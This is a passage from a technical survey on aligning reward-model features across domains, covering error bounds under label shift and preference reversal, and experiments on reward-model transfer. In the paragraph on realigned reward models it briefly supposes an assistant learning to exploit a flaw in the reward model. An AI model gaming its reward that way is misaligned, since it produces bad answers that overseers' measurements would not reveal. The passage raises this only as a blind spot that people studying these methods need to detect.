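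The theorem also uses a different distance from the one DIAL reduces. Its W is the distance between the two domains' prompts and responses themselves, which training can't change, whereas DIAL uses its critic to reduce the distance between their features. *Barycentric-alignment and reconstruction loss minimization for domain generalization* (2021) gives a bound that uses the Wasserstein distance between features, but the bound still includes a term for the combined risk. The theorem behind DIAL could also be restated for features, but it would then have to assume that preferences depend on the features in the same way in both domains. Alignment can break this assumption even when everyone has the same tastes, as in the earlier example where it hid whether a question was serious.

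The bound also depends on the slope K. If the features shrank to a tenth of their size and the reward head's weights grew tenfold, the scores would stay the same. The measured distance would fall by 90%, but K would rise tenfold, so the bound would not improve. DIAL's gradient penalty limits the critic's slope but not the reward head's.

This is consistent with DIAL's results on translated or rewritten posts, where the labels carried over from one domain to the other. But the theorem gives no reason to expect similar results where preferences might differ.

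### Aligning single responses or whole comparisons

The repaired bound uses the distance between whole comparisons, but DIAL's critic takes one response at a time as input. Xian, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking*, studied this difference for search engines, which rank a list of documents for each query. Item-level alignment matches the features of single documents, each processed together with its query, regardless of which documents belong to the same list. List-level alignment matches the features of whole lists, which also makes the items match. Matching only the items doesn't guarantee that the lists match.

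A comparison is a list of two responses, so the same problem can arise in a reward model. Suppose everyone in both domains ranks four possible replies to a question about a router in the same order: a full list of settings, a short list, a link to the manual, and a joke. Forum comparisons pair the full list with the short list and the link with the joke, while support chat comparisons pair the full list with the joke and the short list with the link. Each reply is equally common in both domains, so single responses are already perfectly aligned.

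| Reply | People's ranking | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of settings | 1st | 4 |
| Short list of settings | 2nd | 0 |
| Link to the manual | 3rd | 12 |
| Joke | 4th | 8 |

This reward model ranks both forum comparisons correctly, with an error of 0.018, and both support comparisons wrongly, with an error of 0.991. The Wasserstein distance between the two domains' single responses is zero, so the theorem behind DIAL would limit the target error to 0.018. Here the proof fails at another step, where it averages over the responses a given reply competes against and treats that average as the same in both domains. A language model's general knowledge would probably prevent scores this strange, but neither part of DIAL's loss would. A critic that read both replies together could at least detect that the domains pair replies differently.

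Xian and colleagues prove a bound for list-level alignment, which they describe as the first of its kind for ranking:

target risk ≤ source risk + 4(L_u × L_y × L_g + B × ℓ × L_h) × W(source lists, target lists) + λ*

Risk is how far the ranking falls short of the best possible value of a quality measure. B is the highest value that measure can take, ℓ is the number of items in a list, and W is the distance between the features of whole lists. The bound needs several assumptions:

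- The model turns its scores into a ranking at random, with higher scores more likely to come first. For two items, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.
- The quality measure changes gradually with the true scores (L_u).
- Similar lists have similar true scores (L_y).
- The model's scores change gradually with the features (L_h).
- Within each domain, the original list can be recovered from its features, and similar features come from similar lists (L_g).

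The example with two prompts is a hard case for the assumption about true scores. Xian and colleagues note that this assumption always holds for text, because the number of possible inputs is finite. But L_y may then be enormous, which would make the bound useless.

Being able to recover the original list does not keep λ* small either. On the number line, anyone who knows which domain an input came from can easily undo that domain's shift. The shifts therefore satisfy the assumption that the original list is recoverable, but they still raise λ* to 1.

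Xian and colleagues tested both kinds of alignment on a model that reorders search results. The model learned from web searches with relevance labels, then ranked news articles or biomedical papers, for which it had no labels. Another language model wrote the target queries, and a standard search method found 1,000 candidate passages for each. The table gives mean average precision, which is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top and is 1 for a perfect ranking.

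| Target dataset | No adaptation | Item-level alignment | List-level alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 (news) | 0.2759 | 0.2822 | 0.2901 |
| TREC-COVID (biomedical) | 0.3083 | 0.3087 | 0.3187 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.5008 | 0.4781 | 0.5191 |

On BioASQ, item-level alignment was worse than no adaptation, a case of negative transfer, while list-level alignment was better. Both differences are statistically significant. List-level alignment was best on all three datasets, though its gains over no adaptation were only 0.01 to 0.02. On the news articles and TREC-COVID, it worked as well with about 100 target queries and their candidate passages as with the full set.

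These results suggest that aligning single responses could hurt a reward model even when people in both domains want the same things. Judging whether a passage answers a query is much the same task on the web and in medicine, so reversed preferences probably don't explain the drop on BioASQ. But the evidence is indirect, because search lists are much longer than preference comparisons and relevance is narrower than preference.

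Aligning whole comparisons would require different data than DIAL uses. The critic would need at least two responses to each target prompt, but a support chat usually contains only one answer to each question. The company could have its assistant write a second answer, but the results would then depend on how the two answers differ.

Aligning comparisons could also reduce the pressure to remove domain cues. A cue that is identical in both responses cancels when the reward model compares them. DIAL's critic still pushes the language model to remove such a cue, but a critic that received only the difference between the two responses' features would not.

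But even perfect alignment of comparisons leaves λ* in the bound, so it would not help with the router joke.

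## Lower bounds on error when labels differ, and how far they apply to comparisons

A lower bound on error limits how well a transferred reward model can do, regardless of the training algorithm or amount of data. When two domains differ in how often each label occurs, simple arithmetic gives such a bound for any model with domain-invariant features.

### Approving the same share in both domains

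Suppose a company uses a reward model to decide which replies are good enough to show. People find 90% of the forum's replies acceptable, but only 50% of the support chat's. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the decisions the model computes from them, and it approves the same fraction p of replies in each.

On the forum, it must be wrong about at least |0.9 − p| of the replies. If it approves only 70%, for example, it rejects at least 20% that people find acceptable. In the support chat, it must be wrong about at least |p − 0.5|, so

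joint error ≥ |0.9 − p| + |p − 0.5| ≥ 0.40

Training on forum labels pushes p toward 0.9, so most of this error falls in the support chat. The error arises even if people in the two domains agree about every reply, because the support chat has more bad replies and the model can't reject more replies there.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general form of the bound for classifiers that must accept people from two demographic groups at the same rate. The joint error is at least the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. Some models reach this limit. For instance, if the features rank replies from worst to best within each domain and the model approves the top 90%, its joint error in the example is 0.40.

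Alignment is usually only partial. Zhao and Gordon show that this lowers the limit by the total variation distance between the two feature distributions. This distance equals 2A − 1, where A is again the accuracy of the best possible domain classifier. If A is 60%, the limit in the example falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and at 70% it reaches zero.

One test of the trade-off used 1994 US census data to predict whether adults earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. An adversary tried to predict gender from the features. The strongest adversary setting reduced the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners from 0.189 to 0.028, but raised the joint error from 0.275 to 0.360. A weaker setting reduced the gap almost as much, to 0.032, with a joint error of only 0.295. The theoretical lower bound on joint error is about 0.17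 for both settings, so it can't explain the increase from 0.295 to 0.360. The strongest adversary probably removed other useful information along with gender.

### The bound of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues derived a similar bound for domain adaptation, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measures how much two distributions differ by comparing each with their average, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, behaves like an ordinary distance. Write d_Y for the distance between the two domains' label distributions and d_Z for the distance between their feature distributions. The proof has four steps:

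1. Computing predictions from features can't make the domains easier to tell apart. The distance between the source predictions and the target predictions is therefore at most d_Z. This is the data-processing inequality.
2. A detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). Going from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions, then to the target labels covers a total distance of at least d_Y.
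3. Within a domain, the distance between labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error rate. Together with the first two steps, this gives d_Y ≤ √(source error) + d_Z + √(target error).
4. For any two error rates a and b, (√a + √b)² is at most 2(a + b).

If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, it follows that

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d_Y − d_Z)²

If 90% of replies are acceptable in one domain and 50% in the other, the divergence between the labels is 0.147, so d_Y is 0.383. When the features are perfectly aligned, d_Z is zero and the joint error is at least 0.073. This is valid but far below the 0.40 from the simple argument. With perfect alignment, this bound is half the divergence, which never exceeds the difference between the two rates, so it is at most half of Zhao and Gordon's bound.

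The bound still holds with a separate feature extractor for each domain, as long as both feed the same final rule. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended it to any number of labels, so it covers a set such as "comply", "refuse" and "ask for clarification". They also proved it for a variant of adversarial alignment in which the second network receives the features combined with the model's predictions. Under their bound, if the source error is zero and alignment is perfect, the target error is at least half the divergence between the label distributions.

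They summarise the result as "the better the alignment of feature distributions, the worse the joint error". This overstates the theorem, which shows only that alignment raises the lowest error any model could reach. A model whose joint error is well above that limit can still improve with alignment. In the approval example, alignment could cut the joint error from 0.60 to 0.45, even though no further alignment could bring it below 0.40.

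### Why the bound is zero for comparisons

When comparisons are in random order, the first reply wins half the time in every domain. The label distributions are then identical, so both lower bounds are zero even if every preference is reversed between domains. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their number-line example, where the labels split evenly in both domains. The theorem gives a bound of zero there, although the joint error after alignment is 1.

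The bound has to be zero because it covers every invariant map, including those that happen to let one rule fit both groups, such as the mirrored alignment of the number line.

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that when label proportions differ between domains, features can't have the same distribution in both domains, overall and within each label, unless they lose information about the label. In the approval example, suppose good replies look alike in both domains and so do bad ones. Mixing good and bad replies 90 to 10 gives a different overall distribution from mixing them 50 to 50, and a critic can detect the difference. To hide that difference, the language model has to give some bad support replies the features of good forum replies.

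The table shows the least joint error in three cases where everyone within a domain agrees.

| Case | Best possible invariant map | Map that matches replies by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly ordered comparisons, same preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Randomly ordered comparisons, all preferences reversed | 0 | 1 |
| Single replies, same standards, 90% and 50% acceptable | 0.40 | Can't align the domains perfectly |

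Label shift and preference reversal are therefore separate dangers, and checking for one does not detect the other. If a developer finds that labels split evenly in two sets of comparisons, this shows only that the order was random. In the earlier example, where the new version of an assistant always comes second and wins 50% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other, the lower bound is 0.20 even if preferences agree across the domains.

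### Describing the reply instead of its position

The approval argument can still apply to comparisons, even when the replies are shuffled, if the label describes the winning reply instead of its position. Suppose the aligned features show which reply is a joke. Whether the model picks the joke then depends only on those features, so it must pick the joke equally often in both domains. If jokes win 82% of the time on the forum and 18% in the support chat, the joint error on those comparisons is at least 0.64. If everyone within each domain agrees, so that jokes always win on the forum and never in the support chat, the joint error is at least 1.

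This version fails for the mirrored map, whose features no longer show which reply is which. But forum votes depend on jokes, so training on those votes favors features that identify jokes. A developer can check whether the aligned features keep this information by training a classifier to find the joke from them. Knowing how often jokes should win in the target domain is harder, because it requires target labels or a well-founded guess.

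Another theorem from Tachet des Combes and colleagues doesn't require naming a particular quality. It uses the total variation distance between source and target features, computed only on comparisons in which people prefer the first reply. If alignment is perfect and labels split evenly in both domains, the joint error is at least half that distance. In the earlier example where 30% of preferences reverse, the distance is 0.30, so the theorem gives a minimum of 0.15, while the true minimum is 0.30. This bound doesn't fall to zero when preferences reverse, but calculating it requires target labels.

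### Where label shift affects a reward model

Label shift matters most when a company uses reward scores for something other than ranking replies to the same prompt. The examples below apply the bound to invented numbers and are not experimental results.

DIAL aligns the features of single replies, so perfect alignment would give scores the same distribution in both domains. Suppose a fixed threshold lets through 90% of forum replies, all of them acceptable. It then also lets through 90% of support replies, and at least 44% of those are bad. The model may still rank the support replies perfectly, so a test of its accuracy on comparisons would not reveal the problem. Average scores would not reveal it either, because alignment makes them equal across domains.

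If the ranking is good, a separate threshold for the support chat would solve this, because the bound applies only when both domains use the same rule. But a reward model trained only on comparisons is a poor basis for any threshold, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves its comparisons unchanged. The company would first need to make scores comparable between prompts, for example by also training on ratings of single replies.

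The closest published parallel is in anomaly detection, where a model scores how unusual an input is and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve (2020), in *Anomaly Detection with Domain Adaptation*, proved the same kind of lower bound for detectors with invariant features. Their detector improved for about five passes through the training data and then got worse, which they attribute to the bound. They argue that the label distributions must differ because "normal" means something different in each domain, but this treats a difference in what the labels mean as a difference in how often they occur. Two types of engine can have different definitions of normal and still each be faulty 5% of the time, in which case the bound is zero.

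Suppose an assistant should refuse 2% of requests from a company's own staff and 20% of requests from the public, and everyone agrees which ones. A reward model compares a helpful answer with a refusal for each request. If its aligned features show which reply is the refusal, the refusal must score higher equally often in both domains. A model that learned to prefer the refusal for 2% of staff requests will therefore prefer it for only 2% of public requests. It will then favour the helpful answer for at least 90% of the public requests that the assistant should refuse.

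**Selecting replies across prompts.** Developers sometimes score a large pool of replies and keep the best ones as training data. Suppose 90 of 100 forum replies and 50 of 100 support replies are good, and the developer keeps the 140 replies with the highest scores. A model that compared quality correctly across domains would keep exactly the good ones. With perfectly aligned scores, the selection takes 70 from each domain. Even if the ranking within each domain is perfect, this discards 20 good forum replies and keeps 20 bad support replies. Choosing the best of several replies to one prompt doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order of those replies.

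Wu and Choudhury realigned a reward model to the assistant's latest answers after each round of training. In a set of comparisons, half the replies are winners and half are losers. Suppose the assistant improves until 90% of its answers are as good as the winners. Perfect alignment with the old replies would still give half of the new answers features typical of winners and half features typical of losers, so the joint error in telling good answers from bad ones would be at least 0.40. The average score wouldn't show the improvement. It also wouldn't show a decline if the assistant instead learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model and most of its answers became bad.

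In Wu and Choudhury's experiment, the realigned reward model nevertheless trained a better assistant than a fixed one did. Their alignment was probably only partial, so a difference in average quality could have remained. Training the assistant may also have required only that the reward model correctly rank answers to the same prompt. The risk should grow with the weight on alignment and with the change in the assistant's quality.

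### When one group feels more strongly

Two groups can prefer the same replies to different degrees. Suppose the better reply typically wins by 90% to 10% on the forum and by 60% to 40% in the support chat. The order is the same, so removing the domain cue doesn't have to cost any accuracy. But the model's confidence is also something it computes from the features. If the features of whole comparisons are aligned, its average confidence c must be the same in both domains, and

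|0.9 − c| + |c − 0.6| ≥ 0.30

The model is therefore overconfident about customers, underconfident about forum voters, or both. If it learned from forum votes and kept the order right, it predicts 90% for customers too, and the usual training penalty would average 0.98 on customers' labels. Predicting 60% would lower the penalty to 0.67, and predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.69. So a model can rank every pair of replies correctly for customers and still have a higher penalty than one that always predicts 50%. If the model trained on equal numbers of labels from both domains, it would predict 75%, and its penalty on customers' labels would be 0.73, which is still higher than 0.69.

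The reward model's confidence affects how an assistant behaves. A 90% preference corresponds to a score difference of 2.2, and a 60% preference to a difference of 0.4. Standard reinforcement learning rewards the assistant for high-scoring replies and penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. If that penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring reply's probability to the other's by 9. Customers' preferences would justify multiplying it by only 1.5, so the assistant would change its style far more than customers want.

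A model that misjudges how strongly a group values each quality can also rank replies wrongly when those qualities compete. Suppose forum voters and customers both like jokes and practical detail. A joke is worth 2.2 points to forum voters but 0.4 to customers, while detail is worth 1.0 to both. If one reply has only the joke and the other has only the detail, forum voters choose the joke 77% of the time and customers choose it 35% of the time. A model that applies the forum voters' values to customers would therefore rank these replies in the wrong order for customers, even though both groups like both qualities.

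But a weaker preference in the labels may reflect careless annotation instead of weaker feelings. If customers also prefer the better reply 90% of the time but press the wrong button 37.5% of the time, their labels will show a preference of 60%. The forum's higher confidence would then match customers' real preferences more closely than their own labels do. A developer needs repeated judgments of the same comparisons to tell these cases apart.

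Strength is a number, so predicting it is closer to regression than to classification. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) describes exactly which combinations of accuracy and invariance features can achieve in regression, but only part of the achievable range for classification.

### Lower bounds for ranking

Xian and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the results for classification "do not directly apply to ranking". They left open whether their own upper bound for ranked lists has a matching lower bound when the true scores shift between domains.

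A useful lower bound can't depend only on how often each score occurs. Suppose every list has the same number of items in random order, and the features record only the correct order. Every order is equally common in both domains, so the features are perfectly aligned, and a model that reads the order from them makes no mistakes. This holds even if most items are relevant in one domain and few are in the other. A lower bound that covers this case must therefore be zero, for the same reason as with two replies. A stronger bound must account for how the correct order depends on the features. For pairs, the formula for the least joint error under perfect alignment already does this by comparing the two groups' preferences at each value of the features.

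Luo and Ren offer something similar. Their theorem concerns the disagreement between the two domains' labelling rules, measured by the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the groups' preferences at the same features. With equal amounts of data from both domains, and features that differ between domains no more than the labels do,

disagreement at the same features ≥ information about the domain that the features give once the label is known

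This bound is informative for randomly ordered comparisons, unlike the one based on label proportions. If the features are aligned and 30% of preferences reverse, both sides of the bound equal 0.30. The bound can also be positive when preferences differ in strength but no ranking changes. For example, when typical wins are 90 to 10 in one domain and 60 to 40 in the other, both sides equal about 0.09.

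The theorem explains why a critic given only features can fail to detect a reversal in preference. If forum voters always prefer the informal reply and customers always prefer the formal one, the features can have the same distribution in both groups, yet anyone who also knows which reply won can tell which group a comparison came from. Luo and Ren instead recommend reweighting the source labels to match the target's proportions, then aligning the features within each label.

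That requires knowing or estimating the target's labels. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that unlabelled target data can't determine how features and labels occur together if the relation between them may change. A company can sometimes use complaints or a small audit to estimate what share of its replies are acceptable, then use the approval argument to see how much error alignment would force. But to calculate a bound that detects reversals, it needs to know which replies its customers prefer.

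## How invariant features have performed in experiments

Researchers have tested domain-invariant features for about a decade, mostly in image and text classification. In most of these experiments, the same input has the same correct label in every domain, so reversed labels can't explain the failures of invariant features. Experiments on reward models across preference datasets are fewer and more recent. People's preferences may really conflict across those datasets, but it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from that conflict or from another cause.

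### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

Zhao and colleagues followed their lower bound with a test on three sets of digit images. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. They trained a small network on labelled digits from one set and unlabelled digits from another, using a domain classifier with gradient reversal. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising.

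Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for too long hurts when label proportions differ, as their bound implies. The digit 1, for example, makes up 19% of SVHN's training images and 11% of MNIST's. By the same reasoning as in the approval example, the differences over all ten digits are large enough that perfectly aligned features would force a joint error of at least 0.14. Their bound gives a minimum of only about 0.01.

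The curves are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Target accuracy can also fall because the network overfits the source, or because alignment matches one digit in the source with a different digit in the target. The plots show the unadapted network's accuracy as a single horizontal line, so readers can't tell whether it also declined during training. Researchers could isolate the effect of label proportions by resampling the images so that every digit is equally common in both datasets. If accuracy still fell, differing label proportions could not be the cause of that decline.

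A developer who could watch only source accuracy would not notice such a decline.

### Comparisons with well-tuned baselines

Some early successes of invariant features may have depended on weak baselines. In domain generalization, a method learns from several labelled domains and is then tested on another without having seen any of its images, even unlabelled ones. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms for this task on seven image datasets under identical conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain, repeated the whole study three times, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

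A baseline trained on the labels from all source domains together beat the best published result on each of the four benchmarks tested, with the help of a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. On PACS, which mixes photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method.

Four of the other algorithms match feature distributions. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) use a domain classifier with gradient reversal, and C-DANN does the same separately for each label. CORAL matches the features' means and covariances, and MMD matches their distributions using maximum mean discrepancy. The table shows average accuracy on unseen domains for three ways of choosing the settings.

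| Method | Settings chosen on the source domains | Settings chosen by holding out one source domain at a time | Settings chosen with test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

None of the nine algorithms beat plain training by more than one point on average. The method of choosing settings changed DANN's accuracy by seven points, more than the largest difference between algorithms in any column. An apparent success or failure of alignment can therefore come from tuning alone. These results also don't test the arrangement DIAL uses, because DANN could align only the source domains with one another.

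One of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, does contain a reversal. Each image is a coloured digit with one of two labels. The label matches the digit's shape 75% of the time in every domain, but it matches the colour 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. The most likely label for any given image in the third domain is therefore the opposite of its most likely label in the other two.

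A model that used only shape would be right 75% of the time in every domain. With settings chosen on the source domains, plain training averaged 52.0% and DANN 51.5%. There was little reason to expect alignment to help. Both colours are about equally common in every domain, so colour alone doesn't reveal the domain, and training against the domain classifier doesn't lead the network to discard it.

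DANN reached only 58.3% even when its settings were chosen using test-domain labels. Invariant risk minimization reached 70.2%, but it needed those labels to do so. It looks for features on which the same final layer is best in every source domain, so it takes the source labels into account.

Colored MNIST treats colour as a distraction that a good model should ignore. Suppose colour instead stood for something people care about, such as informality. A model that knew the domain could predict from colour in the first two domains and reverse the prediction in the third, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 90%. The shape-only model would be between 5 and 15 percentage points less accurate in each.

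### Unlabelled data from the target

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested alignment with unlabelled data in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. WILDS is a collection of datasets whose domains differ for practical reasons, such as the data coming from different hospitals or countries. The researchers added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of these datasets and ran alignment methods on six of the eight. The table shows the results for those six outside the source domains. Higher is better in every row.

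| Task | Plain training | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in images from a new hospital (accuracy) | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| Classifying land use in later satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Identifying animals at new camera sites (macro F1) | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| Estimating wealth in new countries (worst correlation, urban or rural) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
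| Predicting the activity of new kinds of molecule (average precision) | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Predicting star ratings from new reviewers (10th-percentile accuracy) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

Plain training did at least slightly better than both alignment methods on every task, although some differences are within the noise. For the animal photographs, the unlabelled images came from cameras other than the target ones.

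A programming error is unlikely to explain DANN's results. Sagawa and colleagues checked their implementation on DomainNet, a standard benchmark, where DANN beat plain training at transferring from photographs to sketches. Poor tuning is also a less likely explanation than in earlier work, because they tuned every method on labelled data from additional domains, which a developer with only source labels would not have.

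The unlabelled data did help some methods. On the tumour images, SwAV, which first trains the network on unlabelled images, reached 91.4%. Noisy Student, which has one network label the images for another, reached 86.7%. Both relied heavily on altering the images, for example by changing their colours, and text is harder to alter in this way.

What counts as a tumour doesn't depend on the hospital, so reversed labels can't explain DANN's drop from 82.0% to 68.4%. But training was unstable, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 7 to 9 points across repeated runs for both plain training and DANN. Label proportions could contribute to the failures on the animal photographs, because some species are much more common at some sites than at others. Sagawa and colleagues did not vary the proportions separately, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

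Of these tasks, predicting star ratings is the closest to predicting preferences. Two reviewers might write nearly the same text but give different numbers of stars. A model that reads only the text can't predict that difference, which could limit every method. Even a model trained with labels for the additional reviews reached only 56.4, about two points more than plain training. However, the experiment doesn't measure how often reviewers with similar texts disagree, so it can't show that differing standards caused the low scores.

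### When pretrained features already suit the target

Modern language models were trained on far more varied text than the networks in these older studies, so aligning their features might matter less. A 2026 experiment on sentiment partly supports this. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues kept several language models frozen and trained a small network, called an adapter, on top of their features to classify Yelp and Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They then tested the adapter on film reviews and financial news.

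On film reviews, alignment made almost no difference for the three sizes of Qwen3 embedding model tested. The best gain from DANN, MMD or both was 0.003 in macro F1, a score that weights the positive and negative classes equally. The unadapted adapters already scored between 0.878 and 0.928, so there was little left to gain.

The differences were much larger on financial news. FinBERT in the table is a small language model with extra training on financial text. The last column shows contrastive training, which uses source labels to pull together examples with the same label but doesn't align the domains.

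| Language model | No alignment | DANN | MMD | DANN and MMD | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.637 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.665 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.331 | 0.412 | 0.399 |
| FinBERT | 0.902 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.891 | 0.978 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the language model lacks features suited to the target and can hurt when it has them. With alignment, the smallest Qwen3 model's score more than doubled, while DANN lowered FinBERT's by 0.106. The researchers think DANN made the adapter suppress the financial information in FinBERT's features. If so, freezing the language model doesn't prevent the loss, because an adapter on top of it can still discard information. But the original features remain available, so a developer could train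 a new adapter.

The evidence for this is thin. The financial test set has 93 sentences, so FinBERT's drop amounts to about ten sentences. Each figure comes from a single run, except for the largest Qwen3 model. The alignment losses also had the same weights for every model, so better tuning might have changed the order.

The low scores without alignment are also suspicious, because two of the three Qwen3 baselines scored below the 0.49 or so expected from random guessing. In a separate test, the largest Qwen3 model reached 0.944 on the same financial sentences after training with all the losses together and adapting to film reviews first. Its features therefore contained what the task needed, so its baseline score of 0.421 probably reflects a failure of training. Part of the smallest model's gain may also come from fixing a failed baseline rather than from bringing distant domains together.

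Tran and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, an older language model, but only with all the losses together. It scored 0.848 on film reviews and 0.748 on financial news. They didn't test it without adaptation, so these results don't show whether adaptation helped.

### Reward models across preference datasets

With reward models, the correct label itself may change between datasets. Le and colleagues studied three helpfulness datasets (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpful part of HH-RLHF) and three harmlessness datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and the harmless part of HH-RLHF). They trained on one dataset and tested on the others in its category, without using any target data.

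The table shows the accuracy of Llama 8B reward models trained on each helpfulness dataset's own labels. Rows give the training data and columns give the test data.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF (helpful) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

Training on a different dataset lowers accuracy by 4 to 12 points compared with training on the target's own labels. Every score is well above 50%, so preferences in these datasets agree more often than they conflict. But overall accuracy can't distinguish a model that is reliable on most comparisons and systematically wrong on the rest from one that is less certain about everything, and either could score 61%.

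The datasets differ in ways unrelated to preference. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the helpful subset of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, while human annotators labeled the other two. The preference for length probably doesn't simply reverse between datasets, since the longer response wins 56% of the time in HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback and 59% in HH-RLHF.

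Le and colleagues were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from a dataset's labels and then labels new comparisons for a larger model, the student. They suspected that training on one dataset pulls the student's features toward whatever is peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, called anchoring, adds a penalty on the squared distance between the student's features and those of a frozen copy of the original language model:

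loss = preference loss + λ × average squared change in the features

The average covers the tokens in both responses, and λ is 0.0001. Anchoring only discourages the student from moving far from the features it started with. It doesn't try to make two domains look alike, and it needs no target texts or critic.

Anchoring sometimes helped a great deal. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on HH-RLHF without anchoring and 61.2% with it. The anchored student did about as well as a model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels, but far worse than the 72.6% from training on HH-RLHF. Le and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the students' features to predict HelpSteer3 preferences. It was 4.9 points more accurate on HH-RLHF when it used the anchored student's features. Even without an adversary, ordinary training had evidently made information useful for HH-RLHF harder to read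 from the features.

Across all settings, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other training methods. This count overstates its consistency because the 60 comparisons include two measures of transfer that are identical unless the student does worse than its teacher on the source. When Le and colleagues instead counted how often each method came closest to a model trained on the target's own labels, anchoring did so in 11 of 24 transfers.

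The small model's labelling mistakes account for only a small part of the remaining loss. Anchored students fell an average of 5.45 points short of models trained on the target's labels. When a model trained on the source dataset's own labels replaced the student, the gap was still 5.22 points. Improving the source labels would therefore help little.

Anchoring also failed in one case. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on HH-RLHF, 2.61 points below its small teacher and 2.57 points below the student without anchoring, so this is negative transfer. Changing λ or the anchored layer did not fix this, so poor tuning is a less likely cause.

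The other Qwen results suggest that the two datasets may conflict. The student that scored lowest on HelpSteer3, at 64.2%, scored highest on HH-RLHF, at 67.6%. The three students that scored 73% to 76% on HelpSteer3 scored only 57% to 59% on HH-RLHF. This would fit if some of HelpSteer3's preferences were wrong for HH-RLHF. But that student's labels were also produced differently, using principles written out by the larger model, which could explain its advantage. With Llama, the anchored student did better than the ordinary one on both datasets, so the pattern isn't general.

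### From engineering answers to cooking answers

Karouzos and colleagues tested assistants trained on preferences with five methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO train an assistant directly on a fixed set of preferences. PPO and GRPO first train a reward model, then use it to score answers that the assistant writes during training. In one test, the assistants learned from preferences from AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, then answered questions from AskCulinary, a cooking forum. GPT-5-nano judged whether each answer was better than the one forum voters had preferred.

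Changing forums did little harm by this measure. The assistants won about as often on cooking questions as on engineering questions, usually around 60% of the time. Pseudo-labelling, in which a larger language model supplies the preferred answers for the target, raised Llama's win rate on cooking questions to between 72% and 76%.

But the judge may have missed a real difference in what the forums' users want. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, an assistant trained on AskEngineers explained that the vegetables soak up fat and keep it from smoking or catching fire. The judge rated such answers as helpful. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, the win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6% for the assistant trained with DPO on AskEngineers and rose from 75.5% to 79.0% for the one trained on cooking pseudo-labels.

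If the judge in a test of domain-invariant rewards applies one standard to every domain, the test will tend to show that one standard works everywhere. The revised judge only partly solves this problem, because the researchers chose what it should penalise. One could instead test whether a reward model trained on AskEngineers predicts the votes on AskCulinary.

A small gap between domains isn't necessarily good either. In the test that moved from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, a Llama assistant trained with DPO on Reddit preferences won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit and 58.1% on news. With GRPO, the assistant won 62.6% and 58.8%, a far smaller gap, mainly because it did worse on Reddit. PPO lowered the win rate on Reddit from 59.6% to 44.3%, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to its unstable training.

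To test whether pseudo-labels help only because the larger model writes better answers than people do, the researchers also had it summarize Reddit posts, a control that most of these studies lack. Training on these Reddit summaries raised Llama's win rate on news from 36.1% to 44.2%, while training on the larger model's news summaries raised it to 83.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having examples from the target domain. Training on a tenth of the news summaries worked just as well.

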